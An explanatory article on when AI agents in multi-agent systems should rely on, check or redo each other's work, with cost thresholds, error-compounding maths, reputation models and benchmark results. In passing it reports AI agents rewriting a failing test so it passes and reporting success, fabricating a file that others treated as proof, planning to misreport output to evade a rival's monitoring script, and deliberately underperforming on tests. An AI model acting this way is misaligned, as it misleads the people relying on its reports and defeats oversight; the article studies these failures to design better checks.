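# When AI agents should rely on one another: trust and incentives in multi-agent systems

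## What it means for one AI agent to trust another

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to complete a task. Most current agents run on a large language model, with added software that lets the model use tools, read the results and try again. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a multi-agent system as several such agents working together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, adds the condition that the agents can affect what the others do or know. This influence makes trust an issue. It might come through a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that several agents read and write.

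An agent that receives another agent's output can use it as it stands, spend effort checking it, or set it aside. The right choice depends on how reliable the other agent is, whether its goals give it reason to report honestly, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### A patch and a test report

Suppose an online shop wrongly charges sales tax on the full price when customers use a discount code, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The developer is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent works as an orchestrator, splitting up the job and handing the parts to other agents. A coding agent writes a patch, a small set of changes to the shop's code. A reviewing agent runs the shop's tests on the patch and sends back a report. Both are subagents because they carry out tasks for the orchestrator. Agents with no authority over each other are peers. The orchestrator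 must decide whether to merge the patch into the code that customers use.

Working systems look much like this. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists an orchestrator-subagent pattern and a generator-verifier pattern, and the shop combines the two. Such systems are still uncommon outside coding. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in mid-2026, found that companies rarely connect agents by design, whereas commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

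The reviewing agent's report can contain claims, work and instructions. If it states that all 140 tests pass, that is a claim, and the orchestrator can check it against the test log. If it includes a new test for refunds, that is a piece of work, and whether it is fit for its purpose doesn't depend on what the agent says about it. If it tells the orchestrator to merge at once and delete the old tax routine, that is an instruction, which is neither true nor false but requires the authority to give it. Even a reviewing agent that finds every bug has no authority to order a deletion. According to Reid and colleagues, agents tend to assume that requests from upstream have been approved, so an agent that lacks a permission can get another agent that has it to act on its behalf.

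One kind of content easily turns into another, as when a false claim comes to look like a piece of work. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that there was no list, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof. Four agents spent four days on the search, although humans kept telling them that the list did not exist.

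### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is one agent's readiness to depend on another that could let it down. If an orchestrator could check all of another agent's patch without using time or compute, it would not need trust. Trustworthiness is how far the other agent's competence and honesty actually justify depending on it. Trust is calibrated when an agent adjusts how much it relies on another to fit the other's actual reliability and the stakes.

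Definitions differ on whether trust is a belief or a disposition to act. The survey *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines it as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, "given an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also treats it as a belief, about whether an agent can carry out a task within its stated constraints and its unstated intent. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) draws on psychology to distinguish perceived trustworthiness from the willingness to depend. This distinction is useful because the same belief can lead to different actions. An orchestrator that believes, say, 95% of a coding agent's patches are correct might merge a change to a help page unread but test a change to the payment code. The distinction also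 makes trust observable in software, because we can count how often a language model checks another agent's work without settling what the model believes.

An agent relies on another when it uses the other's output without redoing the work, for example by merging the patch. Deference is narrower, because an agent defers only when it adopts another's answer in place of its own. Suppose the orchestrator reads the patch, concludes that it mishandles refunds, and then drops that conclusion because the reviewing agent found nothing wrong. If the orchestrator was right, its deference has lost the system a correct objection. An agent can also rely on another's output without trusting it. It may run doubtful code in a sealed test environment, for instance, because a failure there would do no harm.

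### Failures of competence and failures of honesty

An agent can let another down because it could not do the job or because it misreported what it did. Ramchurn and colleagues borrow from Castelfranchi and Falcone a list of beliefs that bear on a decision to delegate. The delegating agent has to believe that the other is competent to do the task. It also has to hold three beliefs about the other's aims, which are that it intends to do the task, will stick to that intention, and has motives to help that will outweigh any contrary ones.

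The coding agent fails in competence if it misreads the tax rule and writes a wrong formula, and in honesty if it cannot get a test to pass, rewrites the test so that it always passes, and then reports success. Either way, the shop breaks and the orchestrator receives the same report of success. But past work is better evidence about competence than about honesty. Ordinary mistakes turn up in checked and unchecked work alike, so a sample of old patches is fair evidence about the next one. False reports made for gain are more likely when nobody will check, so a clean record on inspected work is much weaker evidence about the rest.

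In practice it can be hard to tell incompetence from malice because, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, the way agents currently carry out sub-tasks is too opaque. They think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also point to controlled studies in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. In July 2025, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues judged in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that most of the risk to organisations came from unreliability, not deception. A year later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described deceit that arose simply from conflicting tasks. Three agents had orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and one of them planned to have its version report the wrong language so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. Because the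 experiment was built around conflict, it cannot show how common such behaviour is in ordinary work, but it does make it unsafe to assume that every false report is an honest mistake.

Some failures occur in the handoff between agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that accurately passes on a travel request that has no departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is leaving from head office and buys a ticket from the wrong airport. The remedy is a form with a required field for the departure airport, because an empty field prompts a question. An empirical study they cite attributes roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination of this general kind.

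### Trust in a partner and trust in the rules

An orchestrator has to judge its partners, but its designers can also set rules that leave it less to judge. Ramchurn and colleagues call the first approach individual-level trust. An agent forms beliefs about its partners' honesty and reliability from its own past dealings, from what others report, or from reasoning about their abilities and motives. The second is system-level trust, where the rules of the interaction make honesty advantageous or dishonesty impossible. Such rules include protocols under which agents gain nothing by lying, mechanisms that publicise bad conduct, and requirements that agents show credentials before taking part.

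Their clearest example of such a protocol is the Vickrey auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 100 to a bidder. If it bids 120 and a rival bids 110, it wins, pays 110 and is 10 worse off. If it bids 80 and the rival bids 90, it loses an item it could have bought for 90. Bidding 100 avoids both losses, so the seller can trust the bid without knowing anything about the bidder. Bidders, however, are not protected from the auctioneer, who alone sees the bids and can invent a second bid just below the highest. An open auction with rising public bids prevents this, but it gives bidders no reason to reveal what the item is worth to them.

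Most real designs need both levels because, as Ramchurn and colleagues argue, protocols cannot always secure honesty without losing some efficiency, and individual agents cannot always gather or process enough information to judge one another. In the shop, the designers could have a separate server run the tests and sign the log, with neither subagent able to alter it. The orchestrator would then not have to rely on the reviewing agent's honesty to know whether the tests passed. It would still need to estimate competence, since tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

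Individual judgement depends in turn on a system that can establish each agent's identity, because a track record is of little use if an agent can behave badly, leave, and come back under a new name. Reid and colleagues identify three sources of trust: direct knowledge of the other party, as when one company runs every agent; a third party that vouches for it; and inference from its behaviour over many interactions, which they warn can be manipulated. Anthropic argues for rules by analogy with markets, courts and peer review. These human institutions change the incentives around communication so that misplaced trust comes to light, but they do not make individuals better judges of truth. Agents, by contrast, start out with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

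### How errors grow along a chain

Even a 5% error rate per step can make a long chain of agents unreliable. An orchestrator may pass a plan to one agent, that agent's code to a second and the test results to a third, with each relying on the work before it. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, the errors are independent and nobody checks the work, then the whole chain is right with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps at 95%, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

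| Each step right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To bring the ten-step chain back up to 95%, every step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Checks change the sum, though not always for the better. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for a chain with a fallible checker at each step. Let *c* be the chance that the checker catches a real error and *r* the chance that the system then repairs it. Let *f* be the chance that the checker flags a correct step by mistake and *b* the chance that the needless "repair" breaks it. The reliability of each step becomes

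*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

Suppose *p* is 95% and a good checker catches 80% of errors, of which 90% are repaired. It also raises false alarms on 5% of correct steps, and 20% of those alarms cause damage. Each step is then right 97.7% of the time, and the ten-step chain about 79% of the time. Now suppose a poor checker catches 30% of errors, of which half are repaired, and raises false alarms on 10% of correct steps, with 30% of those alarms causing damage. The chain is then right about 48% of the time, compared with about 60% with no checking.

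*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) shows how a signal decays when agents only pass a message on. If each hop preserves a fraction γ of the signal, a fraction γᴸ remains after *L* hops, and more relaying can't restore what was lost. A step in the chain helps only if it adds new evidence. A reviewing agent does this by running the tests, but not by paraphrasing the coding agent's summary.

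The independence assumption is the weak part of the 60% figure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models, each working alone. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts about 33% on tasks four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to errors that persist after an agent takes a wrong turn. Correlation between errors cannot be the whole explanation, because if ten steps always failed together, the chain would succeed 95% of the time, not 60%. Later steps probably also get harder, or the agents get worse at them. Consistent with this, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. In *Beyond pass@1*, however, average success across the ten models fell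 from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones and then levelled off, at 52.1% on very long ones.

Those runs involve single agents, but the pattern may persist with a second agent. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

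### The price of too little trust

Checking everything also takes work. If the orchestrator writes its own patch to judge the coding agent's, two patches get written and only one is used. Chu and Huang point out that exhaustive verification defeats the purpose of delegating, and their experiments suggest that current models tend to check too much. In 32 of their simulated collaborations, no available test was worth its fee, but six of the seven models still kept buying tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32. The models bought 108 needless tests in total, and 61 of them would have brought no benefit even if they had been free, because no result could have improved the decision that followed.

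Tomašev and colleagues note that well-founded trust reduces how much monitoring and verification a delegating agent must do. They also describe a "complexity floor", below which tasks are short, predictable and of little consequence. For these tasks, the overhead of negotiating, specifying and checking can exceed the value of the task, and the agent does better to do the work itself. Anthropic reports in *Building multi-agent systems* that developers often build several agents where a single one would perform better.

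## Accept, check or redo: deciding whether to rely on an output

An orchestrator that receives a patch can merge it, check it first, or discard it and write its own. The cheapest choice depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the patch is right, *L* the loss from merging a wrong one, *c* the price of a check and *r* the price of redoing the work. (Here *c* and *r* are prices, not the catch and repair rates in Dastidar's formula.) Assume for now that the check finds every error and never flags correct work, and that redone work is always right. The expected costs are:

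- accept: (1 − *p*)*L*
- check: *c* + (1 − *p*)*r*
- redo: *r*

The orchestrator spends *c* on every check, and another *r* on a rewrite whenever the check finds an error. Accepting is better than checking when (1 − *p*)(*L* − *r*) < *c*, which means *p* > 1 − *c*/(*L* − *r*). The formula has *L* − *r* rather than *L* because catching an error avoids the loss but still requires a rewrite. Checking is better than redoing when *p* > *c*/*r*.

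Suppose a wrong patch costs the shop 10 dollars in refunds and repairs, a perfect check costs 0.5 and a rewrite costs 2. If *p* is the probability that the patch is correct, the orchestrator should merge it unread when *p* is above 1 − 0.5/8 = 0.9375, check it when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.9375, and rewrite it when *p* is below 0.25. A check is most useful at *p* = 0.8, where merging and rewriting both have an expected cost of 2. Checking reduces that to 0.4 plus the price of the check, so a check that costs more than 1.6 isn't worth buying at any *p*.

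### When there is no check to buy

Without a check, the orchestrator should accept when (1 − *p*)*L* < *r*, which means when *p* is above 1 − *r*/*L*, or 0.8 in the shop. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for a model that can act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a human. If an error costs four times as much as the human's time, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

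They then estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models switches from handing a decision over to acting. They told each model how accurate predictions in similar cases had been, and recorded how often it handed the decision over. GPT-5-mini began to act more often than not at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B handed decisions over so often that its fitted threshold was above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted these thresholds. Telling a model about the four-to-one costs helped most when the model also had room to reason. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice in 62.0% of cases at first, in 63.9% when it was told the costs, and in 78.8% when it could also reason at length. These are small models by late-2026 standards, but the spread suggests that a developer should measure a model's threshold before relying on it.

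Redone work can also be wrong. If the replacement is right with probability *q*, redoing costs *r* + (1 − *q*)*L*, and the threshold for accepting falls to *q* − *r*/*L*. With *q* at 0.9, the orchestrator should keep any patch that is more than 70% likely to be right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) uses this formula for a weak agent that can hand over to a stronger one partway through a task, and adds the cost of the steps the weak agent still has to take. The weak agent should sometimes continue even when its chance of success is slightly below the threshold, because the next step may show with little extra work whether it is on the right track, and it can still hand over afterwards.

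### Checks that miss errors

Suppose the check now misses half of all errors but still raises no false alarms. The orchestrator loses 0.5 by running it. If the patch is wrong, the orchestrator is equally likely to lose 2 on a rewrite or 10 because the check missed the error, an average of 6. The expected loss from checking is therefore 0.5 + 6(1 − *p*), so checking is the best option only when *p* is between 0.75 and 0.875.

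| Chance the patch is right | Accept | Perfect check | Check that misses half | Redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 1.30 | 2.90 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 8.00 | 2.10 | 5.30 | 2.00 |

The range of probabilities in which checking is worthwhile narrows at both ends. Checking a patch that is 90% likely to be right no longer justifies the fee, and a patch that is 60% likely to be right is cheaper to rewrite than to check, because the check would miss too many errors.

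False alarms narrow the band further, because they trigger rewrites of good work. If the check misses a share *m* of errors and rejects a share *f* of correct patches, checking costs

*c* + *pfr* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*r* + *mL*].

At the value of *p* where checking helps most, the check is worth *r*(1 − *r*/*L*)(1 − *m* − *f*) before subtracting its fee. In the shop, that is 1.6 times the difference between the share of errors it catches and the share of correct patches it rejects. A check that costs 0.5 therefore needs a difference of at least 0.31 to break even.

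Current AI code reviewers can fall well short of this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected only 23% of the wrong code and 7.8% of the correct code, a difference of 0.15, which would make its review worth at most 0.24 in the shop. GPT-6 Astra caught about 60% of the errors but also rejected 58% of the correct code, so its verdict carried almost no information. The test was hard because every error had already got past the agent that wrote the code, but those are the errors that an orchestrator needs a reviewer to catch. The three GPT models also accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37–52% of other models', which is a reason not to let a model review its own patch.

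The loss from a wrong patch can include failures in later work. In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, agents worked through chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request started in a fresh conversation, on whatever code the last one had left. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 93.9% of requests when nothing they built on was broken, on 89.4% when one earlier request had failed, and on 69.1% when three or more had. Part of this decline is because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the developers' own code. Across the ten models, agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed. So the loss *L* should be larger for a patch that other work will build on. If *L* rises from 10 to 30 in the shop, the threshold for merging a patch unread,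 given a perfect check, rises from 0.9375 to about 0.98.

A reliable external check does help. When the agent received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its code, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, and repaired code was as good a base for the next request as code that was correct from the start. False alarms did little harm in this setting beyond wasting compute. Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct submission in ten at random, which lowered completion by at most 2 points, because about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working.

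### What a check is worth

A check has value only if its result could change what the orchestrator does next. Suppose the orchestrator has a patch with *p* = 0.6 and can run the check that misses half of all errors. Without the check, it should rewrite the patch, and it should do the same if the check finds an error. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the patch is right rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which is still below the 0.8 needed to accept. The orchestrator should rewrite the patch whatever the check shows, so the check would have no value even if running it used no resources. An orchestrator could easily run it by mistake, because it does reduce uncertainty about the patch.

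The general measure of a check's usefulness is the value of information, which is the expected loss from the best decision now minus the expected loss from the best decision after a free check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) traces the principle to Ronald Howard's work in 1966. The paper also shows that scoring a check by how far it lowers the expected loss from a fixed action, such as merging, fails. Good and bad results average out to the original estimate, so that score is always zero before subtracting the fee for the check, and an agent using it would never check anything.

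Doctors apply the same rule when they decide whether to treat, test or send a patient home. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports thresholds for hospital patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis. A test is useful when the chance of disease is between 8.2% and 97% for a stable patient, or between 0.08% and 23% for an unstable one. At a 30% chance, a stable patient should therefore have a test, but an unstable patient should have treatment at once, because even after a negative result the risk would be too high to withhold treatment.

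Higher stakes usually call for more checking, but only up to a point if the check is imperfect. In the shop, with *p* held at 0.9 and the check that misses half of all errors, the orchestrator should accept the patch if the loss *L* is below 12, check it if *L* is between 12 and 28, and redo it without checking if *L* is above 28. Above 28, the expected loss from errors that the check would miss is too high. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the last resort is to decline the action.

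They also built a gate that decides whether an agent should confirm a remembered fact before acting on it. An old delivery address, for example, may be good enough for routine documents but not for an expensive parcel. When they changed only the size of the potential loss, the gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It allowed no harmful actions in the high-loss group, whereas a version that ignored the loss allowed 64.2%. In a simulated set of phone tools, the gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy with the same information, and neither allowed a harmful action. In a second environment, AppWorld, the gate spent 21.3% less, but the agent completed 28.0% of tasks instead of 30.5%.

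Timing matters for the same reason. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) examines coding agents that can stop to compare alternative actions before taking the next step. Agents that made these comparisons only in the final phase of a task, on 4% of all steps, solved 76.6% of tasks. Agents that made them on every fifth step solved 75.0%, although they checked five times as often. The gap is small, but the extra checks at fixed intervals did not raise the success rate.

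A more expensive check is worth buying only if it saves more than its extra fee. Suppose the check that misses half of errors costs 0.5, and a careful reviewer who catches 90% of them costs 0.9. At *p* = 0.85, the reviewer catches another 40% of errors, which saves 0.15 × 0.4 × 8 = 0.48 for an extra 0.4, so the shop should pay for the reviewer. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for a pipeline whose cheap test tool may have broken without anyone noticing. Under that rule, knowing whether the tool is broken has no value if the same check would be best either way. The paper's results come from a mathematical model and simulations, not from working agents.

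### Delegating in order to learn

So far we have considered each patch in isolation. If the orchestrator will work with the same coding agent again, accepting a patch also produces evidence about the agent, provided that the orchestrator later finds out whether the patch worked. If it writes the patch itself, it learns nothing about the agent. The best choice for the current patch alone may therefore lead to worse decisions about later ones.

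Chu and Huang capture this with a recursion, a formula that works backwards from the last decision:

*Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*) = E[*c*ₜ | *h*, *a*] + Σₒ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) *V*ₜ₊₁(*h*, *a*, *o*)

*V*ₜ(*h*) = minₐ *Q*ₜ(*h*, *a*)

Here *h* is everything the agent has seen so far, *a* is an action, *c*ₜ is the cost in round *t*, and *o* is the feedback from that action. *Q* is the total expected cost of taking action *a* now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. *V* is the lowest *Q* among the available actions. The scenarios have three rounds, so *V*₄ = 0.

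In one of the scenarios, a partner has three jobs to do, of types X, Y and X in that order. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good, succeeding 90% of the time, and a 30% chance that it is weak, succeeding 30% of the time. Failing the first, second and third jobs costs 4, 8 and 12 respectively. For each job, the agent can instead pay for a backup that always succeeds, at 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 respectively, but it then learns nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's skill at X, making it equally likely to be good or weak.

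If the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises to 87.5%, then falls to 72.5% after allowing for the software change. Delegating the last job then has an expected cost of 3.18, which is less than the backup costs. If the partner fails, delegating the last job would have an expected cost of 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup. The result of the Y job makes no difference, since skill at Y is independent of skill at X. Delegating the first job has a total expected cost of 6.63, compared with 7.54 for starting with the backup.

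Most of that gap comes from the first job itself, where delegating costs 1.12 on average and the backup costs 1.8. The other 0.23 is the value of what the agent learns. If the first backup cost only 1.0, it would cost less than delegating on the first job, but delegating would still have the lower total cost over all three jobs, at 6.63 against 6.74.

### How well language models choose

Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios in 23 categories, such as resolving conflicting advice, allocating tasks and choosing contracts. Each scenario requires three decisions. The rules specify every probability and cost, so the recursion gives the best action at each point. The table shows how often each of the seven models they tested made all three decisions optimally, then lists results from three narrower tests.

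| Model | All three decisions optimal | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Accepted a higher cost now to learn (of 15) | Right in both paired histories (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 | 30 |
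| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 | 29 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a language model can make these decisions almost perfectly when given the rules. Formatting errors partly explain the weakest score. A run ended if the software could not read an answer, which accounts for at least a third of the scenarios in which Qwen fell short and more than half of those in which DeepSeek did. Haiku completed every run, so its score of 58.3% is better evidence of poor judgement.

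The 108 needless tests all come from scenarios with two partners, one of whom may be replaced before the work starts. In 107 of them, the model tested the partner who was certain to stay. The result would remain relevant, but it was not worth the fee. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and lowered later losses by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol bought it. In 42 scenarios a test was worth its fee, but Haiku skipped it in eight of them and Qwen in five. Because Haiku bought too many tests in some scenarios and too few in others, a general instruction to check more or to check less would not correct both faults.

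Models were worse at learning through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action had a higher immediate cost but gave better evidence for later decisions. In one of them, an agent could follow one adviser's route at an expected cost of 1.860 or reserve two advisers' routes at 1.837. Reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked, not which adviser to trust. Over three rounds, reserving both costs 9.28, while following one adviser costs 8.68. Sonnet chose the action with the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and Haiku did so in all 15.

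Sonnet sought information when the option to get it was clearly labelled. For seven of these tasks, Chu and Huang made a matching version in which the same kind of evidence came from a paid audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but in the originals it never chose the more informative way of dividing the work. An orchestrator that behaved this way would pay for reviews but overlook what it could learn by handing out small jobs and watching the results.

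Models were similarly short-sighted when helping their partners. In an assembly task, support could raise one partner's success rate by about 16 points or the other's by about 23, for the same fee. Sonnet chose the larger improvement, but the smaller one would have given a lower total expected cost (12.4 against 14.3) because that partner's part mattered more to the later work.

The paired histories distinguish responding to evidence from using it well. In each of the 36 pairs, a model faced the same kind of decision after two different histories. The best action changed in 31 pairs and stayed the same in five. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed or kept their action as they should have in every pair, but they did not always pick the right actions. In one pair, a partner had worked under a default contract. After a success, the cheapest choice overall was to keep that contract. After a failure,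 it was to pay more for a performance contract, which could get extra effort from the partner. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They adjusted in the right direction but bought too much protection both times. A study that measured only whether models become more cautious after a failure would have counted this as well-calibrated trust.

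To test whether the models erred only because they miscalculated the probabilities, Chu and Huang gave them the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios and left only the choice of action. This corrected some errors and introduced others. Among decisions with the same history, Haiku corrected six mistakes and made five new ones, while Luna corrected four and made three. Qwen appeared to gain the most, rising from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but only two decisions improved among those where it gave a valid answer both times. For most models, a better estimate of *p* would not be enough, because they also have trouble turning the estimate into an action.

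The benchmark's main limit is that its scenarios state probabilities and costs that real work leaves unstated. An orchestrator with a real patch has to estimate *p* from the coding agent's record or other agents' reports, and it needs a rough estimate of how often its check fails and what a bad merge would cost. A good score therefore shows only that a model can use these numbers when they are given. An experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gives some idea of how much worse a model can do without them. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to compare expected costs before acting, and it chose correctly almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate its predictions were likely to be. When they removed that figure, the model used an invented one, and its score fell to about 84%.

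An error in *p* does harm only if it changes the action taken. With the shop's original prices and a perfect check, an orchestrator that puts *p* at 0.9 when it is 0.7 loses nothing, because it should check the patch either way, at an expected cost of 1.1. If it puts *p* at 0.95, it merges the patch without checking it, and the expected cost rises to 3. Shaikh proves a bound of this kind for agents that decide when to hand over their work, and concludes that better-calibrated estimates matter more than a cleverer decision rule.

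## Estimating an agent's reliability from its record and from other agents' reports

To use the thresholds from the shop example, an orchestrator needs a value for *p*, the chance that a patch is right. It can estimate *p* from the coding agent's past results, reports from agents that have worked with it, or published tests of the model it runs on.

### Counting successes and failures

The simplest estimator counts results. If an agent has *r* successes and *s* failures behind it, the estimated chance that its next job succeeds is

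(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

From here on, *r* is the number of successes and no longer the price of a rewrite. An agent with no record gets an estimate of one half. The formula comes from assuming that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any results arrive. After the results, the probability density of a rate *x* is proportional to *x*ʳ(1 − *x*)ˢ. This is a beta distribution, and the formula gives its mean.

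An agent that succeeded on 8 of 10 jobs gets an estimate of 0.75, and one that succeeded on 80 of 100 gets 0.79. The second estimate is much more certain, with a 95% chance that the agent's true success rate lies between 0.71 and 0.87, compared with 0.48 to 0.94 for the first. This difference doesn't affect whether to accept, check or redo a single patch, because the expected costs of those options depend only on the mean. It matters for later patches because one more failure lowers the first estimate from 0.75 to 0.69 but the second only from 0.794 to 0.786. The orchestrator can therefore learn more by giving work to the agent with the shorter record.

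A new coding agent passes the shop's threshold for merging a patch unread (0.9375 when the check is perfect) after 15 successes in a row. If it fails once, it needs 30 successes in total.

These calculations assume that the orchestrator knows which patches succeeded. Often it knows only which ones a reviewer passed. The best reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments rejected 23% of wrong code and 7.8% of correct code. If the record consisted of this reviewer's verdicts, a coding agent that was right 80% of the time would pass 89% of its reviews, and one that was right half the time would pass 85%. The orchestrator can correct for this if it knows the reviewer's error rates, but with a reviewer this weak, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of more than six points in the estimate of *p*. The orchestrator may learn more from a few results from customers' use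 of the code than from a long record of reviews.

### Letting old results fade

The plain count gives old and recent results equal weight. Suppose a coding agent succeeds 20 times and then fails three times in a row, perhaps because its operator changed something. The plain estimate is still 21/25, or 0.84. If each result instead loses a fifth of its weight whenever a new one arrives, the three failures count as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 and the 20 successes as only 2.53. The estimate falls to 3.53/6.97, or about 0.51.

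An agent that forgets quickly can never become very sure of another agent's reliability. If each past outcome keeps 0.8 of its weight at every step, even an endless run of successes counts as only five, so the estimate cannot rise above 6/7.

| Weight kept per step | After 20 successes | After 3 further failures | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1 |
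| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

If the shop's orchestrator kept only 80% of the weight of past evidence at each step, it would never merge a patch unread, however good the coding agent was. It would need to keep at least 93% per step to do so.

Designers usually set the weight given to an agent's past record by hand. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) presents a method that learns it instead. The method treats the record as if it were a report from a third party, giving it more weight when it predicts new behaviour well and less when it predicts badly. Old behaviour therefore counts for longer when an agent is steady than when it is erratic. In the paper's simulations, the method gave accurate estimates even for agents that changed their behaviour often.

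### Reports from witnesses

An orchestrator with little experience of a coding agent can ask other agents that have worked with it. Suppose the orchestrator has seen three successes and one failure, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.67 under a uniform prior, and a witness it doesn't know reports 40 successes and no failures. If the orchestrator simply adds the witness's counts to its own, the estimate rises to 0.96 and it merges the next patch unread, almost entirely because of that one witness's report.

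The reputation model TRAVOS deals with this by discounting each witness according to how its past opinions turned out. Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Reputation Assessments*, set out the steps:

1. The agent computes the beta estimate from its own experience, along with a confidence, which is the share of the beta distribution within a chosen distance of the mean. With a distance of 0.1, the confidence is about 58% after 8 successes in 10 and 99% after 80 in 100.
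2. If the confidence is below a set threshold, it asks witnesses for their counts of good and bad results.
3. For each witness, it looks up earlier occasions when that witness gave a similar opinion, and compares the opinion with what then happened.
4. It shrinks the witness's counts according to how well the two agreed, and adds what is left to its own.

If the witness's praise has often proved wrong, the discount might reduce the 40 successes to 4. The estimate is then 0.8, and the orchestrator checks the patch. Because the third step uses only similar opinions, a witness whose praise is unreliable can still have influence when it criticises, if its criticism has been accurate.

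A witness can also be wrong with more or less confidence. Wang, Hang and Singh give the example of a reliable provider about which one witness reports a single failure and another reports a hundred. Both witnesses are wrong, but the first made a much weaker claim, so its error counts as at most a quarter of a bad report, while the second witness's error counts as nearly a whole one.

FIRE, another model that Nunes and colleagues describe, combines four sources: the assessing agent's own experience, reports from witnesses, rules about roles (for example, that agents from the same organisation tend to serve each other well), and references that the assessed agent supplies. Each source yields a score between −1 and +1, and FIRE takes an average that gives more weight to sources with reliable ratings. References save the effort of finding witnesses, but an agent will naturally supply only good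 ones. FIRE weights each report by its age, whereas TRAVOS uses the witness's record, so FIRE gives a recent false report full weight.

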